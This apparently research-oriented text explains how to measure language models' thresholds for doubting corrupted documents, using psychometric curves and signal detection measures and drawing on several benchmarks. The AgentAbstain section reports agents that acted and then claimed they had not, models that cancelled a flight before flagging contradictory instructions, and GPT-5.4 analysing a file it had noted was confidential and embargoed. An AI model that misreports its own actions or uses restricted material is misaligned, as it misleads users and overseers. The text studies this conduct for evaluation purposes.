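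Placing some trials well above the expected threshold can give more precise estimates than putting most of them close to it. In *The psychometric function II*, Wichmann and Hill compared seven ways of placing six stimulus levels. In the two best arrangements, half the levels were easy enough for the observer to be right at least 90 percent of the time. The two arrangements with no level at 95 percent or above gave uncertainty ranges more than twice as wide, on average, as the best ones. Moving one level from 75 to 95 percent improved all twelve estimates they examined.

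Their observers chose between two options, so guessing fixed the bottom of the curve at 50 percent. In a test of objections the bottom is unknown, so the experiment also needs many clean sources to estimate it. For a model like C, a small pilot at 0, 10, 30 and 100 percent would show roughly where the curve rises. The main experiment could then use 0, 15, 25, 35, 50, 75 and 100 percent, with extra trials at zero and at the two highest doses.

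Two high doses are better than one because they show whether the curve has levelled off. If the model objects to 60 percent of reports at both the 75 and 100 percent doses, the remaining misses are probably lapses. If the rate rises from 60 percent at the lower dose to 75 percent at the higher, some of the misses at the lower dose came from weak detection. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* likewise counts errors on the easiest stimuli tested as lapses only if the curve has levelled off.

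Adaptive methods choose each dose based on the responses so far. They can save many trials, but the best doses depend on which parameters you want to estimate. *ALINE* (2025), a method that learns where to measure next, chose stimuli near the threshold to estimate the threshold and slope, and extreme stimuli to estimate the guess and lapse rates. An older method, QUEST+, estimated the guess and lapse rates poorly because it concentrated on the threshold and slope.

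Adaptive methods designed for people may also assume very few lapses. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, for example, assumes errors of this kind on 2 percent of trials. With Model D, such a method would keep mistaking lapses for weak detection. A simple safeguard is to reserve a fixed share of trials for clean sources and the highest doses and let the method place the rest. Fixed doses are often good enough for language models, since a researcher can run hundreds of calls at once. (Choosing documents adaptively is a separate problem, which belongs to item response theory.)

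### Independent evidence

Suppose a model reads 20 reports ten times each at one dose and objects in half of the 200 calls. Treating the calls as independent gives an interval of 0.43 to 0.57. But if the same few reports provoke most of the objections, repeating them adds little information about reports in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a standard formula from survey research for this loss:

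design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of calls per report, and ρ measures how similar the responses to one report are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical responses. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 calls provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to 0.34–0.66. Calling the model once on each of 200 different reports would have been much more informative.

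The bootstrap handles this problem if it resamples reports instead of calls. The procedure is:

1. Draw as many reports as the experiment used, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each drawn report, at every dose.
3. Fit the curve again and record its threshold and parameters.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

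Wichmann and Hill instead simulate new responses from the fitted curve. That works if the trials are independent, but here they aren't, so the interval would be too narrow. Reports can also resemble each other, for example when they share a template. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) created 6,684 pairs of scenarios from 115 templates, so it treated each template as one group when calculating standard errors. If all 200 annual reports came from five templates, the bootstrap should resample templates instead of reports, and five would be too few for a trustworthy interval.

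A thousand calls to GPT-5.5, each with a different report, can locate that model's threshold precisely, but they don't show where other models' thresholds lie. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeated calls in fresh conversations may be independent draws from a model's range of responses, but they are not like responses from different people because they all come from the same trained network. For a claim about language models in general, the sample size is closer to the number of models than the number of calls, and several versions from one company may count for less than the same number of unrelated models.

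### Decoding settings

A model's temperature setting, which controls how randomly it picks each word, can change its curve. In the simplest case, the model answers with a single word, "object" or "accept", and at a temperature of 1 the log-odds of "object" are (x − μ)/s. A temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so they become (x − μ)/(sT). Halving the temperature therefore halves the width but doesn't move the transition point, and at a temperature of zero the curve for a single document becomes a step. Longer answers don't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows why two studies of the same model can find different slopes if they use different temperatures.

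A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Lin points out that rounding in the hardware, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates can alter the output. Conversely, if a researcher's own software stores replies and reuses them for identical prompts, ten repeated calls return ten copies of one response.

Yang and Wang gave Claude Opus 5 the same prompt and the same 20 impossible steel beams on two consecutive days, and it objected to three on the first day and none on the second. Chance could explain the difference, but they could not rule out a change in the service, and they had not recorded dated model versions. A report should state the exact model version, the dates of the calls, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the limits on time and output, and the full prompt.

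### When there is no threshold to fit

Software will usually return four numbers even if the data cannot support them. Yang and Wang mark a parameter as "not estimable" in such cases and give the raw counts and their interval instead. The right report depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | What to report |
|---|---|
| The curve never reaches one half | "Not reached by the highest dose", with the rate at that dose |
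| The floor is above one half | The floor, and how far objections rise above it |
| The rate is already above one half at the lowest dose, but the floor is low | "Below the lowest dose" |
| The rate jumps between neighbouring doses | The two doses, without a width |
| Objections fall again at higher doses | All the rates, and every crossing of one half |

Claude Opus 4.8 objected to none of 20 impossible beams, even though some loads were 30 percent above the point of collapse. Its transition point could lie beyond 30 percent, or its lapse rate could be near 1, and both explanations fit the counts equally well. For Gemini 4 Argon, 15 of 17 misses on the beams were calls that ended without an answer, so a curve fitted to those counts would mostly describe time-outs.

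GPT-6-Luna objected to 19 of 20 impossible beams but also to 15 of 20 sound ones. Its floor was therefore about 75 percent. Objections were already more likely than not at zero dose, so there was no threshold at which they became so. Claude Opus 5.5 objected to all 36 impossible beams, including those only 0.01 percent beyond the limit, and to none of the sound ones. Its threshold was below 0.01 percent, but the experiment cannot show how far below.

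In one set of beams, Claude Fable 5.1 showed a step, objecting to none of six at 0.03 percent and all six at 0.1 percent. These results fit any transition point between the two doses and any sufficiently narrow width, so locating the step more precisely would require testing doses in between. A model that responds to any conflict in the evidence, however small, would also produce a step, at the smallest dose that creates a conflict.

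The four-parameter curve can only rise, so it cannot describe objection rates that fall at high doses, as they may when a researcher replaces the last true passage in a set. If the objection rate goes from 5 to 30 to 70 and then back to 40 percent as the dose increases, it crosses 50 percent twice. A rising curve would hide the second crossing, which is the more interesting one.

A model-free bracket is a useful fallback for most of these cases. Yang and Wang look for the lowest dose at which the model objects at least half the time, both there and at every higher dose. The threshold then lies between that dose and the next lower one tested. Suppose a model like C produces these counts:

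| Figures altered | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections in 20 trials | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 18 |

The bracket is 30 to 40 percent, which contains the true threshold of 31 percent. It requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it is not a confidence interval. Model C's true rate at 30 percent is 0.475, so in about half of all such experiments it would object at least 10 times at that dose, and the bracket would usually shift to 20 to 30 percent. Model D's highest rate is 0.60, so with 20 trials it would object fewer than 10 times at the highest dose in about one experiment in eight, and the bracket would then be "not reached".

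The bracket also doesn't account for the floor. GPT-6-Luna raised 15 false alarms, but by this rule its threshold for beams is "below 0.3 percent", the lowest dose it received, which looks excellent on its own. Researchers should therefore print the floor next to every bracket, and can resample the documents to show how often each bracket would occur.

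## Separating weak detection from reluctance to object

Two models can have the same late threshold, one because it detects false figures poorly and the other because it is reluctant to object. Their responses to clean reports usually show which model has which problem.

Suppose each altered figure moves the bell curve for corrupted reports g units further from the curve for clean ones, so that d′ = gx at a dose of x. The model objects when a report looks more than k units worse than the average clean report. It objects half the time when the centre of the corrupted curve reaches that cut-off, so

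threshold = k ÷ g

A late threshold can therefore come from a large k (reluctance to object) or a small g (weak detection). To distinguish them, we calculate k from the false-alarm rate, using k = −z(FA), and then calculate g from k and the threshold. Model E below has a k of 1 and a g of 0.05, while Model F has a k of 3 and a g of 0.15.

| Figures altered (of 40) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
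| Model E objects | 16% | 23% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Model F objects | 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 50% | 93% | 99.9% |

Models E and F both have a threshold of 20 figures. Model F's threshold would fall to about 7 if a new prompt made it object to 16 percent of clean reports, as Model E does. Model E would have to object to 37 percent of clean reports to reach a threshold of about 7.

This only works with many clean reports. With 20, Model F would almost certainly raise no false alarm, and the usual correction for a rate of zero would put k at 1.98. With 200 clean reports and no false alarm, the same correction would put k at 2.81. For a model this cautious, the estimate depends partly on how many clean reports the researcher used.

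### Why c depends on the mix of examples

The criterion c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two curves, so c = k − d′/2. The midpoint moves when the corrupted reports get worse, and c moves with it even if the model applies exactly the same cut-off:

| Figures altered in every corrupted report | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c for Model E | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| c for Model F | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0 |

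A benchmark of completely ruined reports would make both models look neutral, and one with subtler changes would make both look reluctant. A model with a c of 0.5 on one benchmark and 0.2 on another may therefore have behaved the same way on both. As Dong and colleagues point out, criteria estimated from yes-or-no labels don't share a zero point across benchmarks.

### An evidence scale with a fixed zero

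To get a common zero point, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a test in which a rule computes the strength of the evidence in each question. It is the closest worked example of the separation that a test of doubt needs, but it measures whether models recommend an action, not whether they doubt a source. A positive criterion on FLIPACT therefore means reluctance to act.

Each question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. The state v is 0 when everything is normal and 1, 2 or 3 steps away from 0 when something is "slightly", "very" or "dangerously" wrong. The tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a strength μ from 1 to 3. The evidence score is the number of steps by which the tool brings the state closer to normal:

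ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|

The right answer is "Yes" if the score is above zero.

| State | Tool | ΔU | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (−2) | Humidifier (+2) | 2 − 0 = +2 | Yes |
| Very dry room (−2) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | 2 − 5 = −3 | No |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | Humidifier (+2) | 3 − 5 = −2 | No |
| Dangerously wet room (+3) | Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | 3 − 0 = +3 | Yes |
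| Slightly hot person (+1) | Ice bath (−2) | 1 − 1 = 0 | No |

The first four questions require the same knowledge about the two tools, and which tool helps depends only on the state of the room. A model that knows what a humidifier does but ignores the room's state gets half of the questions wrong.

The main set has 1,880 questions, half with the answer "Yes". Language models labeled each tool's direction and strength, with some errors. When another model rated a sample of 150 tools, it chose the same strength for only 67 percent, although it was never more than one step off. Dong and colleagues simulated errors at that rate and found that such errors make models look more willing to act, so they cannot explain the reluctance seen in the test.

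The study then fits a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity. The criterion is the crossing point τ, the score at which the curve reaches one half. A model with a positive τ outputs "Yes" less often than the rule warrants.

Dong and colleagues tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Among the 39 that answered without step-by-step reasoning, 21 had a well-determined criterion, and 18 of those were reluctant to act. Size alone does not determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Judging by their accuracy on each kind of question, the first approved 44 percent of the helpful actions and 22 percent of the others, while the second approved 76 and 48 percent. These rates give similar values of d′, about 0.6 and 0.8, so the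 releases differ mainly in how readily they answer "Yes".

The models reacted to the sign of the evidence but hardly to its size. These are the median rates for the 21 models:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The jump comes between −1 and 0, one step below the point where the rule switches to "Yes". Every question that scores 0 involves a tool that slightly overshoots, like the ice bath, and the models approved these about as often as they approved helpful actions. If models treated corruption the same way, an objection curve would jump at the first clear contradiction and then stay flat. But FLIPACT conveys the size of a problem only through an adverb and the choice of tool, a much weaker cue than twenty false subtotals.

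The flat stretches also limit what τ can show. In 9 of the 21 models, the observed rate never reaches one half, so τ is a point on the fitted curve that the models' answers never reach. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only its sign and its rank among models. They also found that τ is roughly 3.2 times c/d′. Like k ÷ g, τ can be high for either of two reasons, because the model is reluctant to object or because its sensitivity is low.

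Sensitivity on FLIPACT predicted sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act, with correlations of about 0.7. The criterion on FLIPACT did not predict the criterion, c, on the other tests. The correlation was between −0.02 and 0.19 on three of them, and the 0.51 on the fourth depended on three models. Researchers will therefore have to use documents to measure how reluctant a model is to doubt documents.

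### Models that prefer the word "No"

A model that likes to answer "No" looks reluctant to act whenever "Yes" means acting. Dong and colleagues checked for this by asking 16 models the same questions in reverse, for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake. "No" now means that the model would use the tool. If the model's real criterion is τ_d and its preference for "No" is worth b points of evidence, then

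normal wording: τ = τ_d + b

reversed wording: τ = τ_d − b

The average of the two results is τ_d, and half the difference is b. For Qwen3.5-27B, the normal wording gave +3.07 and the reversed wordings averaged −3.41, so τ_d is −0.17 and b is 3.24. The model usually denied both that using the tool was wise and that it was a mistake, so its apparent reluctance was almost entirely a preference for one answer word. The same was true of two other Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, while the other twelve models remained reluctant after the correction.

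Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models lean towards answering "No" whether that answer expresses agreement or disagreement. But according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly prefer "Yes" and others "No".

A model that tends to answer "No" would seem to doubt a report when asked "Is this report reliable?" and to trust it when asked "Does this report contain false figures?" Researchers can correct for this tendency by asking both questions about the same reports in separate conversations.

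The replies a model can choose from also affect its criterion, c. Dong and colleagues tested when JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text, would call a tool. When JEV judged only whether to make the call, it was very willing to do so (c = −1.15). When it could also choose to ask the user a question, c was +0.02. Adding "answer with a warning" as an option in a test of doubt could change a model's criterion just as much.

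### Moving the criterion on its own

If detection and reluctance are separate, it should be possible to change one without the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations while it answers. They derived the pattern from the difference between a model's activations when it answers "Yes" and when it answers "No". On a test of tool calls, steering raised the share of tasks on which Mistral-Small-24B called a tool from 37 to 55 percent and lowered its c from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by 3 points because many of the extra calls were unnecessary. Steering moved 11 of 16 models significantly towards acting, but only four of those passed every check that the effect was specific to this pattern.

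They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, and separately trained the same four on the right answers. Each cell gives the slope, τ and accuracy on questions held back from training:

| Model | Before | Trained on steered copy | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / +2.33 / 60% | 0.55 / −2.11 / 64% | 1.09 / −0.02 / 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / +1.88 / 65% | 0.73 / +0.86 / 70% | 1.22 / +0.18 / 83% |
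| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 / +2.17 / 59% | 0.35 / +0.30 / 61% | 1.56 / −0.41 / 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 / +3.47 / 59% | 0.42 / +0.19 / 62% | 1.16 / +0.08 / 79% |

Training models to imitate their steered copies changed τ substantially but did not significantly change the slope, though a moderate change remains possible for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. Accuracy rose only slightly, because a better cut-off does little for a model that can barely tell the cases apart. Training on the right answers improved both τ and the slope, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to other tests.

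The shift in criterion did carry over to outside benchmarks, in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the study could score. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points where a model had been too reluctant to object and fell by up to 10 where it had been too willing. A developer who makes a model more suspicious of documents should expect a similar mix of gains and losses.

The models partly learned just to say "Yes", since most of the shift on FLIPACT changed direction with the reversed wordings. But on two benchmarks where "Yes" is not a possible answer, the two models tested still moved further than copies trained only to favour "Yes", so the training had also changed their readiness to act.

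### Agents that should have stopped

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, comes closer to testing doubt because some of its flawed tasks contain conflicting evidence. Here, a positive c means reluctance to stop, the opposite of FLIPACT's convention.

None of the 17 models handled both the sound and the flawed version correctly in more than 59.5 percent of the 263 pairs. The models averaged 28 percent on conflicting evidence, the hardest of the eight categories, and 67 percent when the agent lacked a necessary tool. Scores on conflicting evidence ranged from 15.4 percent for GPT-5.1 to 40.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The models could usually do the work, and their success rate was 43 points higher on the sound versions than on the flawed ones. Closed models did much better than open-weight models when a tool failed (61.8 percent versus 44.1 percent), but only slightly better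 when evidence conflicted (28.5 percent versus 26.1 percent).

The study computes d′ and c over all eight categories together:

| Group | Models | d′, mean (range) | c, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 1.61 (1.46–1.73) | 0.20 (0.01–0.29) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 1.32 (0.99–1.78) | 0.25 (0.04–0.54) |
| Google | 2 | 1.77 (1.49–2.06) | 0.70 (0.56–0.85) |
| Open-weight | 6 | 1.32 (1.27–1.44) | 0.51 (0.35–0.76) |

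Liu and colleagues conclude that criteria cluster by provider. The clusters are loose, since OpenAI's range covers nearly all of Anthropic's and Google has only two models. The software that runs the agent also matters. When Opus 4.7 ran in the software used for the open-weight models, the share of flawed tasks it stopped on rose from 79.0 to 92.2 percent, and the share of sound tasks it completed fell from 76.1 to 69.5 percent.

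Differences between generations are easier to interpret. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d′ barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, but c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model stopped on about 46 percent of flawed tasks, down from 56, and on about 8 percent of sound ones, down from 13. It was more reluctant to stop but about as good at telling flawed tasks from sound ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that training which rewards action could produce this pattern.

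GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at recognising flawed tasks (d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78) but more reluctant to stop (c rose from 0.13 to 0.47). It stopped on about 66 percent of the flawed tasks, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.4, which would look like a decline if the sound tasks were ignored. On those, it stopped only 9 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for GPT-5.4.

In 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those that called for stopping, the agent objected only after acting, saying that it had not gone ahead or could not. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this most often, in about a tenth of the runs on tasks that involved making changes. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Scoring only the final message would count these runs as correct objections.

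### Seeing, noticing and saying

In three of the categories, including conflicting evidence, the problem only comes to light in the output of a tool. Liu and colleagues located that moment in 1,637 runs:

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped correctly | 62.6% |
| The problem appeared and the agent carried on | 27.6% |
| The problem never appeared | 8.6% |
| The agent acted before the problem appeared | 1.2% |

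So in 74 percent of the failures, the agent had the evidence. But a model can receive evidence without recognising what it means, so Liu and colleagues go too far in inferring that these agents mostly lacked compliance, not awareness. In the health log described earlier, none of the models worked out the impossible walking speed, so that failure doesn't clearly show reluctance. GPT-5.4 did clearly show it when it noted that a file was confidential and under embargo, then wrote an analysis of it anyway.

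Skipping the tables also distorts d′ and c. Suppose a model objects to 95 percent of corrupted reports and 5 percent of clean ones when it opens the tables, which gives a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. If it skips the tables in 40 percent of runs and never objects in those runs, its overall rates fall to 57 and 3 percent. Its d′ drops to 2.06 and its c rises to 0.85, so it appears worse at detecting corruption and more reluctant to object, even though the whole change comes from the runs in which it skipped the tables. A researcher can use the logs to find the runs in which the model opened the tables and calculate d′ and c for those runs alone.

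A model may also contain the relevant information without using it in its answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them in reverse. Reluctance cannot explain a reversed ranking, because a stricter criterion makes a model less likely to say "AI" about every text and leaves their order unchanged. A low or negative d′ therefore shows that a model's answers fail to separate the sources, but its activations may still distinguish them.

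For statements containing a negation, the internal activations also separated true from false almost perfectly, even in base models that answered badly. Post-training largely fixed those answers, but on the authorship task it lowered d′ by an average of 0.34. Laubrock's method requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot use it on closed models.

### When the two curves have different widths

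The simple formula for d′ requires the curves for clean and corrupted reports to be equally wide, but corrupted reports may well vary more, because some false figures are obviously wrong and others are nearly right. Pooling reports that have 2 altered figures with reports that have 40 would widen the corrupted curve further.

Suppose the clean curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the corrupted curve has a standard deviation of 2, with its centre 2 units higher. The model only changes its cut-off:

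| Cut-off above the clean centre | False alarms | Hits | d′ | c | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 77% | 1.25 | −0.13 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 16% | 69% | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.26 |

According to d′, the model becomes much better at detecting corruption as it becomes more cautious, but the evidence is the same in every row. The last column allows for the unequal widths. If r is the width of the clean curve divided by the width of the corrupted one, then

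d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + r²)) × [z(H) − r z(FA)]

To estimate r, a researcher can ask the model to rate how likely a source is to be corrupted, from 0 to 100, and count every rating above a cutoff as an objection. Each cutoff, such as 20 or 40, gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates. If both curves are normal, plotting z(H) against z(FA) gives a straight line with slope r. In the example, r is 0.5.

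In the tests by Cacioli mentioned earlier, two versions of Llama 3 8B and one of Mistral 7B each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures, which makes 168,000 trials. The evidence was the average log-probability of the words in an answer, and right answers played the part of the signal. The slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. At 0.52, the evidence varied almost twice as much for right answers as for wrong ones. (The paper's printed formula for d_a multiplies z(H) by the ratio instead of z(FA), which is correct only if the ratio is turned upside down.)

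When the signal and noise distributions have unequal widths, d′ can rise even if detection has not improved. After training Qwen3-8B on its steered copy, Dong and colleagues found that the model's d′ on a test of incomplete problems rose by 0.72, while its area under the curve (AUC) fell by 0.01. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen signal case has stronger evidence than a randomly chosen noise case, and it does not depend on a cut-off. The slope on this test was 1.42, and the apparent gain in d′ came from a large shift in criterion. When studies have only yes-or-no responses, a difference in d′ between two models is hard to trust if their false-alarm rates are far apart.

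Temperature changed both sensitivity and the criterion, although Cacioli had predicted that it would change only the criterion, as changing the rewards does in experiments with people. Between temperatures of 0.1 and 2.0, the AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the model and question set, and c also rose. The higher AUC does not mean that the models knew more, since the accuracy of the base version of Llama on one set of questions fell from 59.2 to 33.6 percent. Raising the temperature changes which answer the model gives, so it also changes what the measured evidence is about. Comparisons of d′ or c between models should therefore use the same temperature.

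The choice of evidence also matters. When Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of correct answers with those of the models' own wrong answers, d_a was about zero in most conditions. With randomly chosen wrong answers, it was between 1.7 and 3.4. The models' own errors were phrased as the models would naturally phrase them, so they looked as probable as the correct answers. A fluent forgery could get past this kind of detector in the same way, so a low log-probability should not count as an objection.

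## Conditions that move the threshold

A model's threshold is k ÷ g, so it moves when the cut-off k or the evidence per false figure g changes. For Model F from the previous section, a prompt that lowered k from 3 to 2 would lower the threshold from 20 altered figures to about 13. With k still at 3, a report long enough to reduce g from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise the threshold to 30.

Researchers must keep such conditions fixed or vary them on purpose. They also need clean reports under every condition, because false alarms show whether k has changed. Where the studies below allow a comparison, prompts and context usually changed the criterion much more than they changed sensitivity. Few of these studies used corrupted sources, so they are better evidence of what to control than of how far an objection curve would move.

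### Confidence in the answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested in four phases whether a model's confidence determines when it abstains. In the first phase, models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions.

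In the second phase, the models could also abstain. GPT-4o did so on 56.6 percent of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. At a confidence of about 77 percent, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

In the third phase, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B to test whether changing its confidence changes how often it abstains. They steered it using the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2 percent of questions without this steering, 66.5 percent with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers estimated that 67.1 percent of the effect came from changes in Gemma's confidence in the options and 26.2 percent from changes in how it turned confidence into a choice.

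Between these extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5 to 93 percent, but its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2 to 53.7 percent. So when Gemma abstained more, it did so almost as often on questions it would have got right as on those it would have got wrong. In signal detection terms, steering acted like a large shift in criterion in a model with low sensitivity.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated level. GPT-4o abstained more as that level rose, but it was too cautious. The fitted curve gives the stated level at which it abstained half the time:

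stated level = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

At 80 percent confidence, this is about 46. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered every time at that level.

Every question had a right answer on the list, and none came with a document. Confidence in an answer may be a poor guide to doubt about a source, because a falsified table can support a perfectly clear profit margin. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested a similar distinction on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had an answer and others had none. Wagner trained simple classifiers on the models' confidence in their answers and on their internal activations. These are the ranges of the AUC, where 0.5 is chance:

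| Signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Confidence tracked whether an answer was correct but barely tracked whether the question had a correct answer. The near-perfect score for activations is partly an artefact of the questions' wording, since a classifier given only the words reached 0.87. Wagner therefore also used real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false assumption. On these questions, the words-only classifier scored only 0.59, compared with 0.69–0.73 for activations and 0.50–0.58 for confidence.

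These results are compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding. Models may well abstain when their confidence is low, but that will not protect them from a false premise that leaves their confidence high. A test of doubt should therefore include separate questions about the source and the answer.

### Information that doesn't reach the answer

Classifiers trained on a model's activations, like Wagner's, are called probes. A probe can succeed where the model's answer fails, because the answer also depends on whether later processing uses the information in those activations.

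A gap of this kind can have different causes. In a pilot by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages themselves. No model labelled more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI under any of the five prompts. Yet Opus 4.6's confidence ratings separated the AI messages from the human ones with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90. Its sensitivity was moderate to good, but its criterion for answering "AI" was so strict that this didn't show in its yes-or-no answers.

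The reversed rankings in Laubrock's main experiment, by contrast, can't come from a strict criterion. To locate the cause, Laubrock swapped internal states between base models and their post-trained versions. In the two models tested this way on authorship, swapping the states at the words after the text, such as the question, transferred the change in answers from the middle layers onwards, but swapping the states of the text itself did not. Post-training had changed how the models used the text when they processed the question.

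Laubrock also added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to a model's training data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chat messages. A developer who trains a model to spot false figures in annual reports should therefore check whether it has become worse at spotting them elsewhere.

### Stated odds

Telling a model how common corruption is should change its criterion but not its sensitivity, since a base rate carries no information about any particular source. Laubrock told the models that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts came from an AI. Increasing the stated rate from 20 to 80 percent raises the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so a perfect reasoner would raise its log-odds that each text came from an AI by ln 16, or 2.77.

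The base models shifted by less than the ideal amount, and most post-trained models shifted by more. For a text that gives no clue either way, a perfect reasoner would put the probability of AI authorship at 20 percent under the first statement and 80 percent under the last. A model with half the ideal shift would go from 33 to 67 percent, and one with one and a half times the ideal shift would go from 11 to 89 percent.

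Both errors would move a doubt threshold. In the earlier example, with 10 percent of reports corrupted and equal costs, a model using the ideal criterion of +1.46 catches 24 percent of the corrupted reports. A model that reacted one and a half times too strongly to the stated 10 percent would have a criterion of +2.20 and catch only 7 percent. Researchers can detect either error by stating two different base rates for the same reports and comparing the shift in c with the ideal shift.

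### Stated reliability

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. In one experiment, the prompt described the hint as coming from a predictor that was right with probability r and otherwise equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options.

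If the hinted option is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the hint should therefore multiply the option's odds by

3r ÷ (1 − r)

and shift its log-odds by the logarithm of this number. For a predictor that is right 5 percent of the time, the factor is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or 0.158. An option that the model considered 50 percent likely should fall to 14 percent, a shift of −1.85 in log-odds. The average shift for Qwen 3.5 2B was +2.53, which would raise that option to 93 percent.

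| Declared accuracy | Ideal shift | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 1% | −3.50 | +2.83 | +1.68 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the hint even when its declared accuracy was no better than guessing (25 percent) or was 0 percent. Both also moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent. As declared accuracy rises from 5 to 95 percent, the ideal shift grows by 5.89, but Qwen's grew by only 1.46 and Gemma's by only 0.40.

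The models moved away from an option when a hint directly denied it. When they were told that a professor thought a certain option was wrong, the average shifts were −3.1 and −1.5. They did not infer from a low accuracy that an option was wrong, and a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still produced a shift of +0.44 in both models. Larger models may use such information better, but Guo and colleagues could not test this because they needed hundreds of runs per question.

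Guo and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c. But with ordinary hints from a professor, a friend or a dog, the average shift was about the same whether the model had given an option a high or low probability. That resembles a shift in criterion, although the shift varied a lot between questions.

A researcher can't assume that a model will discount a report just because the prompt calls it unreliable. Labels such as "audited" or "unverified" should stay the same at every dose of corrupted evidence, unless the experiment is about the labels.

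### Stated penalties

Under the payoff rule, a model needs more confidence to answer as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and found that abstention hardly changed. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which newer models have overtaken. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure, but these models answered nearly every question, even in a very hard set. Their stated confidence and accuracy hardly changed either, so there is no sign that the penalties moved criterion or sensitivity.

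Explicitly telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then applied the payoff rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on the hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, where always abstaining would have scored 0. The models' stated confidence was useful, but it was too high for the rule to correct their decisions completely.

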